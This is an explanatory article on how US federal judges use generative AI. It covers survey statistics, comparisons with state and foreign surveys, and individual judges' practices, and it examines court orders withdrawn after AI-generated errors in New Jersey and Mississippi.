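Judges use AI more often outside work. Of the 108 who answered the question about home use, 41 (38.0%) use it daily or weekly, compared with 22.3% at work. They plan trips, look for restaurants, repair appliances and write sympathy notes. One tries to make memes for group chats, and another has ChatGPT draft prayers for a non-profit's meetings. The comparison is rough, because the home-use question did not name any tools and many judges counted Google as AI. Eight of the 24 published answers from weekly users mention only Google or its search results.

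Mostly the same judges use AI in both places. Of the 80 who ever use it outside work, 63 (79%) also use it at work. Of the 28 who never use it outside work, only six (21%) do. (Both shares are calculated from the published percentages.)

Jaitley and colleagues used a chi-square test to check the association between judges' use of AI at work and outside work. The test compares the actual numbers with those expected if the two habits were unrelated. Among these 108 judges, 28 never use AI outside work and 39 never use it at work. With no connection, about 28 × 39 ÷ 108 = 10.1 judges would be in both groups, but the actual number is 22.

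The test repeats this for all 25 combinations of the five frequencies at home and the five at work. It squares each difference, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results. The larger the total, the harder it is to explain by chance. Jaitley and colleagues report a p-value of 4.30 × 10⁻⁶, meaning that if home and work use were unrelated, a total at least this large would occur only about four times in a million. The p-value is approximate because, with only 108 judges across the 25 combinations, many of the expected numbers are very small. But the difference between 79% and 21% is too large for that to change the conclusion.

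A p-value doesn't measure how strong an association is, so they also calculated Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (one answer completely determines the other):

V = √(χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1)))

Here χ² is the total from the chi-square test, n is the number of judges (108) and k is the number of frequencies (5). The result was 0.355, which Jaitley and colleagues describe as moderate. It corresponds to a χ² of about 54. If the habits were unrelated, χ² would average about 16.

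Linna summed this up by saying that a judge who uses AI in private life is more likely to use it professionally. That is correct, but it doesn't mean that using AI at home leads judges to use it at work. Some judges may like new technology and use it everywhere. Others may define AI broadly, counting Google's AI answers, for example, and so report more use in both settings.

Seventeen judges use AI outside work but never at work. Some judges separate the two on purpose. One who asks AI questions every day at home wrote, "I do not ever use AI to work on my cases."

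### Optimism and concern

The researchers asked judges for their general outlook on "AI's potential for the judiciary". The answers were almost evenly divided.

| Judge | Optimistic | Neutral | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 12 (40.0%) | 3 (10.0%) | 15 (50.0%) |
| Magistrate | 14 (46.7%) | 7 (23.3%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| District | 17 (40.5%) | 5 (11.9%) | 20 (47.6%) |
| Court of appeals | 4 | 1 | 1 |
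| All | 47 (43.5%) | 16 (14.8%) | 45 (41.7%) |

The optimists' small lead depends on the six appeals judges. Without them, 43 judges are optimistic and 44 concerned. Bankruptcy judges use AI most often, yet half of them are concerned about it, so a group that uses AI often isn't necessarily enthusiastic about it.

Judges who see benefits mostly wrote about the volume of reading. One called it "a huge time saver" to have AI summarise trial transcripts and find specific testimony, as long as it works only from a closed set of documents. Others mentioned case chronologies, first drafts of timelines and short routine orders. Two of the neutral judges would like help deciphering handwritten filings from people without a lawyer.

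The most common worry in the comments was invented material. One judge found the reports of "zombie cases" terrifying. Another had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. That error is a problem for the optimists, because summarising transcripts is one of the uses they value most. A citator cannot catch an invented witness, so someone has to check the summary against the transcript, which uses up part of the time saved.

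Judges also cannot always catch errors in lawyers' filings. One judge, who has between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at any one time, doubted that chambers would spot fake citations in a brief unless the other side pointed them out.

Other judges fear that people will lose skills they no longer practise. One wrote that judges and clerks need "a diet of research and analysis" to keep thinking critically. Another, whose spouse teaches, had heard about AI's effect on students and added, "The undergraduate students of 2025 are the law clerks of 2030". Checking AI output won't solve this problem, because a clerk can confirm every citation in an AI memo without learning how to find the cases.

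Several judges also complained about the amount of AI-written material they receive. One judge, who was "somewhat optimistic" about AI, wrote that self-represented litigants use it to produce long filings that look sophisticated but are often frivolous, and that chambers still has to deal with them. Another, who was neutral about it, expected AI to help litigious people file more motions, as the internet had, and added that well-meaning litigants may not realise that a good-looking brief is badly wrong about the law.

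Judges are therefore less divided into supporters and opponents of AI than they appear from the percentages. Much of the concern is about lawyers and litigants using AI, and a judge can worry about that while using Westlaw's AI every week. One "somewhat concerned" judge had "no problem with the use of AI as a tool", and many of the optimistic judges insisted on checking everything.

### The headlines and the data

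In the blog post *My law clerks would be wasting 30, 45 minutes, an hour*, Althouse (2026) quotes the Washington Post's original headline, "Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings". She also asks what "use" means in the 60% figure, and whether judges would count work that their clerks had double-checked. The survey let each judge decide what counted as use.

The survey doesn't support "increasingly" because it measured use only once, in December 2025. Use of generative AI has risen since ChatGPT came out in 2022, but the survey can't show whether it was still rising when the article appeared. Some judges had moved away from AI. One let law clerks take part in a trial of CoCounsel, then decided with them that the risks outweighed the benefits and banned AI for case research and decisions. Northwestern's researchers plan to continue and expand their study,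 and repeating the same questions would show whether use has changed.

The article's mention of "draft rulings" also comes from outside the survey. Wu based it on interviews with three judges, of whom only Rodriguez is a federal judge. The other two, Samantha Jessner in Los Angeles and Christopher Patterson in Florida, are state judges, who were not eligible for the survey. The three accounts are good evidence that some judges draft with AI, and Wu does not present them as survey results. He also quotes Michael Navin, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, who said that adoption is "real, but it's early" and that he did not sense overwhelming use by judges.

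Some outlets did not distinguish the interviews from the survey. The photo caption in a reprint, Wu's *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026), credits the Northwestern study with finding that judges are increasingly turning to AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings. Torre News' *US federal judges increasingly turn to AI* (2026) applies the claim to over half of the surveyed judges. In the survey, two of 110 judges said they use AI to draft filed documents. The claim about hearings has somewhat more support, since at least five judges use AI to prepare questions and others use it for summaries and chronologies that could also help them prepare for hearings.

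The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows* (2026) states in its subheading that 60% of judges "rely on AI for legal research and drafting", but 60% is the share who reported any use of any AI tool. Only 30% reported using AI for legal research, and at most 16.4% reported using it for drafting or editing of any kind, including emails. "Rely" is also too strong for a group in which nearly a third said they use AI "rarely".

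The Reuters headline carried by Ground News, *Majority of US federal judges are using AI, study finds* (2026), is closer to the data, but "are using" suggests regular use, and most respondents use AI rarely or never. The ABA Journal's "broad but infrequent" is the most accurate of these headlines.

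## Other surveys and interview studies of judges

No other known study of AI use has drawn a random sample of federal judges, and no repeated survey shows whether judges' use is rising. The other surveys cover US state courts, courts abroad or mixed groups of legal professionals. Most of their figures are lower than Northwestern's 61.6%, but the researchers asked different people different questions in different years, so the gap doesn't show that federal judges are unusually keen on AI.

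The state court figures below come from two Thomson Reuters Institute reports produced with the National Center for State Courts, a research and support organisation: *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025) and *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026). The second, released on 7 August 2026, seems to be the only survey of US judges published since April. Most of the foreign figures come from Gutiérrez and Peralta's *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (2025), which covers three Colombian surveys and summarises one by Brazil's National Council of Justice and one by UNESCO.

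| Respondents | Date | Answers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges (random sample) | December 2025 | 112 | Has used a listed AI tool as a judge | 61.6% |
| US state and local judges and court staff | March–April 2025 | 443 | Court uses generative AI | 17% |
| US state and local judges and court staff | Published August 2026 | 116 | Court has integrated AI into its work | Just over 10% |
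| UNESCO's legal network, 96 countries | Late 2023 | 563 | Has used AI tools at work | 44% |
| Brazilian judges and court staff (all invited) | May–June 2024 | 18,525 | Has used generative AI | About half |
| Colombian judges and court staff (all invited) | July 2024 | 3,152 | Has used AI that makes the job easier or faster | 29% |
| Colombian volunteers, before an AI course | Early 2024 | 1,391 | Has used AI tools at work | 34% |
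| Colombian volunteers, after the course | Mid-2024 | 824 | Has used AI tools at work | 56% |

### Judges who use AI in courts that don't

In the 2026 state court survey, an "overwhelming majority" of respondents said they already use AI at work in some way, mostly public tools such as ChatGPT. But only just over 10% said their court had integrated AI tools into its operations or workflows, and more than seven in ten said it had no plans to do so in the next 12 months. These answers can both be true because a judge can use ChatGPT without waiting for the court to choose a product, pay for it and decide who may use it.

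The 17% from 2025 also comes from a question about respondents' courts rather than their own use. In the same survey, 70% of respondents said their court did not allow employees to use AI-based tools for court business. Someone who used ChatGPT anyway could truthfully answer that the court doesn't use generative AI. The figure isn't a share of courts either, since several respondents could work in the same one. Only 59% of respondents were judges or law clerks, and the rest were mostly administrators and other court staff.

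The question most similar to one in the Northwestern survey is about legal research. About half of the judges and law clerks in the 2026 state survey use AI for it, compared with 30% of the federal judges. Including law clerks probably explains some of that difference, since 39.8% of federal judges said their staff use AI for research. The state figure is also imprecise. If judges and clerks again made up 59% of respondents, there were only about 68 of them, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

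State judges may also need the tools more than federal judges do. One told the Institute, "I no longer have a clerk due to funding issues," and described using AI to transcribe hearings and compare material with case law.

The Thomson Reuters Institute describes both surveys as online questionnaires, but its accounts of the method don't include how it recruited people or how many didn't respond. Its parent company sells CoCounsel and Westlaw, and the Institute urges courts in its 2025 report to plan for generative AI. People interested in court technology may well have been more willing to reply, though none of this makes the answers wrong.

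### What the foreign surveys counted

UNESCO's 44% figure covers prosecutors, lawyers and legal researchers as well as judges, because the agency surveyed its own network. It received an average of fewer than six answers per country. In draft guidelines for courts, UNESCO (2024) described the 44% as "already using AI tools such as ChatGPT" for work, but according to Gutiérrez and Peralta, half of this group had used the tools only monthly or once.

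That leaves about 22% who used AI more often than monthly, almost exactly the share of federal judges who use it daily or weekly. The match is probably a coincidence, since the surveys were two years apart and covered different professions. But in both surveys, regular users make up at most half of the headline figure.

Brazil's National Council of Justice invited every judge and court employee in the country to take a survey. It received responses from 1,681 judges, 15 times as many as Northwestern did, and 16,844 staff. About half of the judges and staff who responded had used generative AI, according to Justen's *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juizes Brasileiros* (2026), a Brazilian law firm's article. Chance error is tiny with this many responses, but self-selection could still bias the results. Only 9.1% of the judges responded, compared with 22.3% in the Northwestern survey.

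Among the Brazilian judges, 70% thought AI would be helpful for searching case law, but only 15% reported using it for that. Respondents most often attributed this to their own lack of knowledge of the tools (51.9%), while fewer cited distrust of the results (32.6%).

In Colombia, the judiciary's governing council asked all court personnel whether they used an AI product "that helps you make your job easier or faster". Just over 8% responded, and 29% of those said yes. This question is stricter than Northwestern's, because a judge who had tried ChatGPT and found it useless could reasonably answer no.

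The other two Colombian surveys went to people who had volunteered for a 50-hour course on AI in the courts. Before the course, 34% had used AI at work, five percentage points more than in the council's survey, which Gutiérrez and Peralta think may be because the volunteers were more interested in AI. After the course, 56% had used it. Gutiérrez and Peralta suggest that the course led many participants to try AI at work for the first time, and that a lack of basic training had kept them from doing so earlier.

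The increase is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Nearly everyone answered the first questionnaire, but the second was optional, and the researchers could not match one person's answers across the two. Thirty-four percent of 1,391 is about 473 people, and 56% of 824 is about 461. The number of known users did not grow, so the whole increase could in principle have come from non-users skipping the second questionnaire.

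That is an extreme case, and the figures for daily use suggest a real change. The share of people using AI daily rose from 5% to 17%. Their number also rose, from about 70 to about 140, which missing answers cannot explain. The course may have caused the increase, but so may the general spread of AI during those months, since there was no comparison group without training.

The Colombian results also show that 10% of court staff aged 56 to 65 used AI daily before the course, compared with 4% of those aged 26 to 35. This gives little support to the idea that older staff avoid AI, although the 10% is only about 16 people.

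The available numbers for England and Wales measure judges' access to AI. The Judicial Office bought 300 Copilot licences for senior judges in July 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question. A year later, the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reported that judges across the courts and tribunals service could use Copilot on their official platform. A licence count is more reliable than survey answers, but it includes judges who have never opened the program.

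### No trend for judges yet

Of these surveys, only the state court one has run long enough to show a trend, as the 2025 edition was the third. That year, 17% of respondents said their court was using generative AI and another 17% said it planned to within a year, so the Thomson Reuters Institute expected about a third to be using it by 2026. In the 2026 edition, just over 10% said their court was using it.

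The 2025 and 2026 figures measure different things, so they don't show that courts are giving up on AI. The 2025 figure is for courts "using" generative AI, while the 2026 figure is for courts that have integrated AI tools into their operations or workflows, which is a stricter criterion. The number of respondents also fell from 443 to 116. A better comparison is the share who said their court provides AI training, which rose from 25% to 39%. If both groups were random samples, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a rise that large. The increase suggests that courts are preparing for AI, but it doesn't show how many judges use it.

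The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of Texas attorneys using AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. Judges' use may have grown too, but the two groups favor different tools. Among the Texas attorneys who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT and 30% use Westlaw or CoCounsel, while more federal judges have used Westlaw's AI than ChatGPT.

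### Interviews with 13 early adopters

In October and November 2025, just before the Northwestern survey, Amy Cyphert of West Virginia University, Jennifer Elek of the National Center for State Courts and their colleagues interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states about their use of AI, for an hour each. All 13 used generative AI, but the researchers had picked them as early adopters, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common its use is among judges.

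The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* calls the group a cross-section of the judiciary. The judges did come from a wide range of courts, from probate and bankruptcy courts to state supreme courts. But they did not represent the range of judges' experience with AI, and judges who had tried it and given up, or refused to try it, would probably have described the risks differently.

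The interviews better explain why judges use AI for some tasks and avoid it for others. Several of the judges interviewed don't use it for legal research, the most common use in the Northwestern survey, because checking the answers takes up the time saved. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that AI had referred many of them to a fictitious case or misdescribed a real one. They mostly use AI for lower-risk work such as ideas for speeches, staff training and meeting notes.

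Some judges also use AI to draft opinions, but only after deciding the case themselves. A survey option such as "drafting documents filed in cases" doesn't show whether the judge decided before the AI wrote the draft. A judge who has already decided can check the draft against that decision, but the draft's framing of the case may influence a judge who starts from it.

Multiple judges compared AI to a judicial intern and said they only ask it questions they already know the general answer to. This is a sensible way to catch large errors, since a judge who knows the law will notice a wrong conclusion. It works less well for details such as quotations or page numbers, which a judge is unlikely to know by heart. It also limits AI to the questions where the judge needs the least help.

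Researchers can also survey people about whether they check chatbot answers, but the responses are hard to interpret. Among the Colombian course participants, only 4% before the training and 1% afterwards said they used a chatbot's answer without verifying or correcting it. Few people would admit to that, and "verifying" could mean opening every case or just rereading the answer.

Many of the judges avoid using AI for confidential or sealed material and are careful about what they type into prompts, according to WVU Today's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026). A detailed question about an unusual case can identify the case even if the judge uploads nothing.

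Judges' precautions vary in strength. Some refuse to put nonpublic documents into free tools, while others use AI only in private or incognito modes. A private mode may keep a conversation out of the user's history, but the company that runs the tool still receives it. More than 80% of users in Colombia had free versions, and Gutiérrez and Peralta warn that the terms often allow providers to train models on what users enter and share it with third parties.

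Every judge brought up hallucinations, but Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, considers bias harder to detect. *Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026) reports an example Braswell gave in a webinar with Cyphert. A judge who asks AI for the legal framework in an employment discrimination case may get an answer that leans towards employers, because the large firms that defend them publish more articles. Braswell was describing a risk she had not measured. But if she is right, a law clerk could confirm every citation in such an answer and still miss the bias. She tries to counter it by asking the tool for contrary views.

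*Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Dhungel and Beute interviewed German judges. The judges liked the idea of automating routine tasks such as issuing orders, but were more critical of software that calculates risk scores for people and cases.

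## Judges who describe how they use AI

Several federal judges have described, under their own names, how they use AI. Their accounts include the steps that a survey answer such as "reviewing documents" leaves out, and show that a judge can fit those steps into ordinary work. They don't show how many other judges do the same, and they reveal little about accuracy because the judges rarely count errors.

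The most detailed accounts come from Xavier Rodriguez, the district judge in San Antonio who co-wrote the Northwestern survey.

### How Rodriguez prepares for a hearing

Rodriguez told Wu that he usually begins by uploading the relevant filings to an AI tool. The tool produces a timeline of the case and a list of the parties' claims, and he reviews both. He may then ask it for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In an area of law he knows particularly well, he sometimes decides the case and then has AI draft the ruling.

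He says he also prepares on his own and treats the tool as "an extra set of eyes". His own preparation is an important safeguard, because a judge who has read the main filings may notice that a timeline leaves out a key event.

He estimates, but has not measured, that a law clerk takes 30 to 60 minutes to write a chronology, and he doesn't estimate how long it takes to check the AI version. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to compare the AI's dates with the filings, the time saved drops to 10–40 minutes.

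Few of the judges Jaitley and colleagues surveyed work like this. Of 110 respondents, only two use AI to draft documents filed in cases, and fewer than 10% use it for timelines or for hearing questions. A judge with all of Rodriguez's habits would have ticked at least four tasks on the survey, which only nine respondents did.

### What a check catches in an age discrimination case

In *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, Rodriguez describes how he would use AI in a hypothetical age discrimination case. He would upload the whole summary judgment record, including the deposition transcripts, and ask the tool to find statements that appear discriminatory.

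Suppose the record contains ten such statements. The tool lists eight, seven real and one invented. A clerk then opens the transcript at each of the eight places and finds that the invented quotation isn't there. The clerk will also notice if the tool has attributed a remark to the wrong person. Reading the surrounding pages should reveal a remark taken out of context, such as a manager repeating an accusation in order to deny it.

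The clerk can't find the three real statements missing from the list with this check, because they have no links to open. The tool may have skipped a remark that sounds harmless on its own. "She won't want to learn the new system" could be about age or about one employee's habits, depending on who said it and when. Or the remark may be in a scanned exhibit without searchable text. Many documents in the federal courts' filing system lack searchable text, according to Rodriguez's article *Judging AI* (*Judicature*, 2025).

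Someone has to read the record, or at least a random sample of the pages the tool didn't cite, to find what it missed. The employee's lawyer can also help the judge, since the lawyer has every reason to quote the worst remarks when responding to the motion. A self-represented employee may not know which remarks matter, so an omission is more dangerous in that case and could deprive the employee of a trial.

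The request is also one-sided. A tool asked to find discriminatory statements may omit evidence that the employer had a different reason for firing someone. Asking for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument, as Rodriguez sometimes does, would bring out some of that evidence.

### Testing AI on a voting trial

Rodriguez tested AI more thoroughly on *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a challenge to about two dozen provisions of a 2021 Texas election law. By his count, the case had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcripts. (The Wall Street Journal reported "hundreds of thousands of exhibits", according to eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous Thinking of a Luddite Judge* (2026).) The court's IT department vetted Merlin, a company that sells document-search software to lawyers, and chambers uploaded about a thousand documents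 to a secure site. The software uses retrieval, so its answers link to the record.

Rodriguez first compared two summaries, one by Merlin and one by an intern, of how curbside voting works (voting from a car outside the polling place). Merlin answered within seconds and drew on several witnesses. The intern had been given only one witness's testimony from one day, so the comparison was uneven. He found the intern's summary more focused and said it would have been more useful for pasting into an opinion.

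The intern reported that the process can take 45 minutes or more, and that a private helper must sign an oath under the law being challenged. Merlin's printed summary omits both facts. A reader could click every link in it, find every statement correct and still not learn about the oath.

Rodriguez then asked Merlin to draft part of a ruling on whether a restriction on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots violated the First Amendment. He had already published his own decision on that issue, and he kept it out of the uploaded documents so that the tool couldn't copy it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind Merlin, wrote 12 pages, of which only two or three were relevant. It discussed other parts of the election law and even parties who were no longer in the case.

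The draft did apply the same legal test as Rodriguez, strict scrutiny, which is very hard for a law to pass. But Merlin had no legal database, and the two sides disagreed about the test. Rodriguez suspects that the tool used the plaintiffs' test only because they had filed more briefs. He didn't test this, but if he is right, the tool reached the correct answer for a reason that would produce wrong answers in other cases.

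His second prompt was much longer, asking only for findings of fact, naming the parties and listing the topics to cover. The ten pages it produced impressed him with specific and accurate examples, such as a teachers' union that had cut back its canvassing and switched to texts, letters and phone calls.

However, Rodriguez asked the tool for conclusions "showing how" the restriction had limited the plaintiffs' speech, and not for evidence that it had left their speech unaffected. He acknowledges that he had to put some of his own judgments into the prompt. That did no harm in a test he ran after the ruling, but a judge who used such a prompt before ruling could easily miss evidence that favoured the state.

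The test also gives only limited support to Rodriguez's claims about speed. He said in Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) that with AI his chambers could have drafted, checked and issued the ruling in two months instead of ten. The successful draft covered only the facts about one restriction. Rodriguez also wrote the prompt after months of work on the case, so he already knew what to ask for, and he gives no figure for how long checking took.

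AI could still plausibly save chambers a lot of time in a case of this size, even if checking its summaries took a long time. He cites a common estimate that an experienced lawyer or paralegal summarises about 25 pages of deposition testimony an hour. At that rate, 5,000 pages would take one person 200 hours, or five working weeks, and his own staff were much slower.

### From experiments to draft rulings

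In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez wrote that he did not use generative AI to draft orders he filed and would not "currently" do so. In April 2026, Wu reported that Rodriguez sometimes did. *Judging AI* cites an announcement from August 2025, so it was finished no earlier than that, and Rodriguez seems to have changed his practice within about eight months.

He was cautious, the article explains, because a judge may become "anchored" to an AI answer, trusting it without checking, or may accept it because it matches what the judge already believes. Deciding first, and using AI drafts only in familiar areas of law, reduces the first risk but does less about the second, since a draft written to support the judge's decision will agree with it. Judges also sometimes discover while writing that their reasoning doesn't work, and a fluent AI draft could make them less likely to notice.

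Rodriguez has also said that he uses no AI for "adjudicative tasks", according to Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. That fits his other statements if he means deciding who wins, but is harder to reconcile with them if the term includes picking out important evidence or finding weak points in a party's case.

His openness has drawn criticism from the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals, which reviews his rulings. When the court decided an appeal in the voting case in February 2026, Judge Edith Jones added a footnote about his Wall Street Journal interview on using AI in a Texas election case. She wrote that it was uncertain whether he meant the case on appeal, but warned that the public must not think federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces the footnote.

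eDiscovery Today, whose author knows Rodriguez from conference panels, replied that he had run the evidence through AI only after he and his clerks had finished their work. That is true of the drafting tests. But his chambers had originally brought in Merlin to find exhibits and testimony while drafting, and he used its summary as a starting point for locating evidence. "Only after" is therefore too broad, though searching a record is a long way from outsourcing a judgment. Other judges who read the footnote may decide to keep their own AI use to themselves, which would make public accounts an even less complete picture.

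### Other judges' methods

Maritza Dominguez Braswell, the magistrate judge in Colorado, restricts AI more than Rodriguez does. Dominguez Braswell (2026) writes in *Judges On AI*, part of a Law360 series, that AI does not evaluate evidence, draft opinions or recommend outcomes in her chambers. Rodriguez's search for discriminatory statements comes close to having AI evaluate evidence.

She often uses AI before hearings with technical witnesses, such as digital forensics specialists. She tells the model to act as that type of expert, gives it anonymised background and asks for a primer on the subject. She avoids asking the model the questions that the witness is coming to answer.

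Dominguez Braswell considers AI riskier in areas she knows little about, because she is less likely to spot an error. By that standard, a primer on digital forensics is a high-risk use. The hearing provides some protection because the witness can correct a question based on a false assumption, though not a mistake the judge never mentions.

For procedural questions, Butler keeps a project containing standing orders and the federal and local rules of procedure, because she doesn't trust the model's recall of the rules. She has told the tool to answer only from a rule, cite it every time and say when it can't answer. She reports that she also uses AI to turn legal jargon into plain language for short hearings with self-represented litigants. She offers these litigants plain-language summaries of her written decisions too, but does not use AI to draft those.

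Dominguez Braswell forms a preliminary view before she turns to AI and verifies information afterwards, as she does with a law clerk's memo. She trains her staff to tell high-risk from low-risk uses, and has prepared dozens of talks for judges, lawyers and students over two years. She also founded the Judicial AI Consortium with Rodriguez and Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana state appeals judge. Judges can ask each other for advice there without vendors present. Rodriguez put its membership at 325, although joining doesn't mean a judge uses AI on cases.

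Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in southern California, has AI build timelines and summarise transcripts for settlement conferences. In technical cases, she asks it what questions the briefs raise. "Some of it is junk, right?" she said in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, but she finds that evaluating the suggestions helps her think. This use is relatively safe because she can ignore a bad question. She and her clerks also use AI to check for invented cases before issuing an order. Like Rodriguez, Goddard also drafts with AI. Bloomberg Law reports that she uses it for initial drafts of orders.

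Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. He described this at an American Bar Association conference in March 2026, calling himself "a little bit of a power user" compared with others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Researching this way lets the judge avoid interrupting the hearing or postponing a ruling, but it leaves little time to read the cases behind the answer. A judge can reduce the risk of relying on a wrong answer by telling the lawyers what the tool found and letting them respond.

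Judge Alan Albright of Texas devoted his piece in the Law360 series to administrative and organisational uses of AI (Albright (2026), in *Judges On AI*). At most five of the 110 judges in the Northwestern survey reported using AI for case management, administrative tasks or transcription. One respondent hoped that AI would eventually add new motions to the chambers' workflow automatically. An error there might leave a motion unread, which is serious but easier to correct than a false statement of law in an order.

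These judges' accounts are not fully independent. Goddard reviewed Rodriguez's article before publication, and Rodriguez and Dominguez Braswell run the consortium together, so the three judges' similar advice about checking everything is not surprising. Judges who write articles and give talks about AI are also likely to be the ones it has worked well for.

### Judges who don't use AI

James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., said at a 2026 privacy conference that he does not currently use AI for his work. Boasberg's main open question was how AI could help without compromising privacy or sealed cases (LaCasse, 2026, *US federal judges discuss the intersection of emerging technology, AI*). He also mentioned the embarrassment of judges whose opinions had included invented citations.

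But Boasberg thinks it would be short-sighted for the courts to dismiss AI. He suggested that people with routine cases might accept an AI ruling that was 95% accurate if the alternative was waiting years for a judge. He added that he would feel lucky to be that accurate himself.

Allison Burroughs, a district judge in Massachusetts, said at the same event that the AI features in judges' versions of Lexis and Westlaw were effectively "blacked out". She thinks AI could help with text that chambers already copy from one case to another, but doubts that it will ever make the judgment calls that cases require. Julien Neals, the New Jersey judge who had to withdraw a ruling, banned generative AI from legal research and drafting in his chambers.

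The survey respondents who avoid AI gave fuller reasons, though anonymously. One tried CoCounsel, decided AI was not worth the risk, and banned it for case research and decisions. Another is unlikely to use AI intentionally until it stops making things up. This judge found the idea of summarising large amounts of data "useful and intriguing", but was put off by the invented witness in a colleague's summary. The judge also expected some colleagues to embarrass themselves by failing to double-check AI output.

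They would be less help to a respondent who worries about missing some nuance even when editing the work of human staff. That judge believes AI multiplies the risk, partly because it hallucinates and partly because it "isn't actually intelligent". The concern applies to Rodriguez's age discrimination example, where a judge who reads only the statements the AI lists cannot know what else is in the transcripts. Another respondent wrote that nothing can replace reading what the litigants submit.

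One judge was worried about fakes and inaccurate information, but also had a more practical reason for not using AI. This judge had not found chambers "at a great disadvantage" without it. Like Rodriguez's estimate of the time he saves, this is one judge's impression of one office.

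## Court orders that contained AI errors

An intern in Judge Neals's New Jersey chambers used ChatGPT on an opinion, although Neals had already banned generative AI from research and drafting. Twenty days after that opinion came out, Judge Wingate in Mississippi issued an order that a law clerk had drafted with help from Perplexity. Both judges later explained in letters what had gone wrong, so these errors are unusually well documented. In three state cases, judges cited invented cases in their rulings that the parties or their lawyers had supplied.

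### The CorMedix opinion in New Jersey

Investors sued CorMedix, a drug company, for allegedly misleading them about whether regulators would approve its main product. The company asked Neals to dismiss the case, and he refused in an opinion dated 30 June 2025.

ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* lists the errors in the opinion that CorMedix's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, wrote to Neals about. The cases cited were real, but the opinion said that judges had let investors' claims proceed in three of them, when the judges had dismissed those claims. One of the three, *Dang v. Amarin*, had rejected the argument that the opinion cited it to support. The opinion also included several quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited for them. It attributed two more statements to CorMedix and its chief executive, although the investors had never alleged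 that either had made them. One was that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", which would have been damaging because regulators had turned the product down partly over problems at the factory.

All of the listed misquotations and misstated case outcomes favoured the investors, who won. An intern could easily have got this result by asking ChatGPT to support a decision already made, but Neals did not disclose the prompts.

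Lawyers in a different case noticed the problems first. Shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had cited the opinion to support their claims. Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* reports that opposing lawyers complained earlier in July of "pervasive and material inaccuracies" in the opinion. The shareholders' lawyers then said they would withdraw the citation.

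Lichtman's letter reached Neals on 22 July and did not ask him to reconsider the result. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, after it had been public for 23 days. He wrote only that he had entered it "in error", as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) reports.

Neals (2025) explained the errors in an October letter to the director of the Administrative Office (AO), which handles administration for the federal courts. The intern, a law student, had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, which broke both the judge's rules and the law school's. The opinion was an early draft that reached the docket by mistake, without going through the chambers' usual levels of review, including cite-checking.

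Neals did not explain who put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it. Legal research also doesn't explain the false quotations from CorMedix, which concern the facts of the case, so ChatGPT may have contributed more than research to the draft.

Neals had given his staff the AI ban only verbally. He has now put it in writing and strengthened the review process. His 60-page replacement opinion in *Levon v. CorMedix Inc*, dated 19 August (Neals, 2025), again refuses to dismiss the case. This is only weak evidence that the errors were harmless, because he had already announced the same result in the original opinion.

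If the Northwestern researchers had asked Neals in early July 2025 whether anyone in his chambers used AI, he could honestly have said no.

### The restraining order in Mississippi

On 20 July 2025, Wingate issued a temporary restraining order against a Mississippi law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Such an order stops someone from doing something until the judge can hold a fuller hearing.

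Most of the errors concerned the case itself. Law&Crime's *'Never seen anything like this'* quotes the motion in which the state's lawyers listed them. Eleven of the 12 plaintiffs in the order had never been named plaintiffs in the case, and two state officials it named as defendants had never been sued in it. The order quoted words that are not in the Mississippi law and relied on four people's declarations (signed written testimony) that were not in the record. It also described effects on three universities that the plaintiffs had not alleged, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*.

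The state attorney general's office asked for a correction on 22 July, and the plaintiffs did not object. Wingate replaced the order the next day, but the new version still cited a 1974 appeals decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that reporters could not find. Vance and Bose (2025) acknowledged in *AI ruling?* that the case might be real but incorrectly cited.

On 28 July, the attorney general's office asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket and explain the errors. He refused on 1 August, calling the errors "clerical", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*.

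Wingate (2025) explained the errors in October. A law clerk had used Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket, and an early draft had again gone onto the docket without the usual review. Perplexity searches the web and links to its sources, but this retrieval did not prevent the errors.

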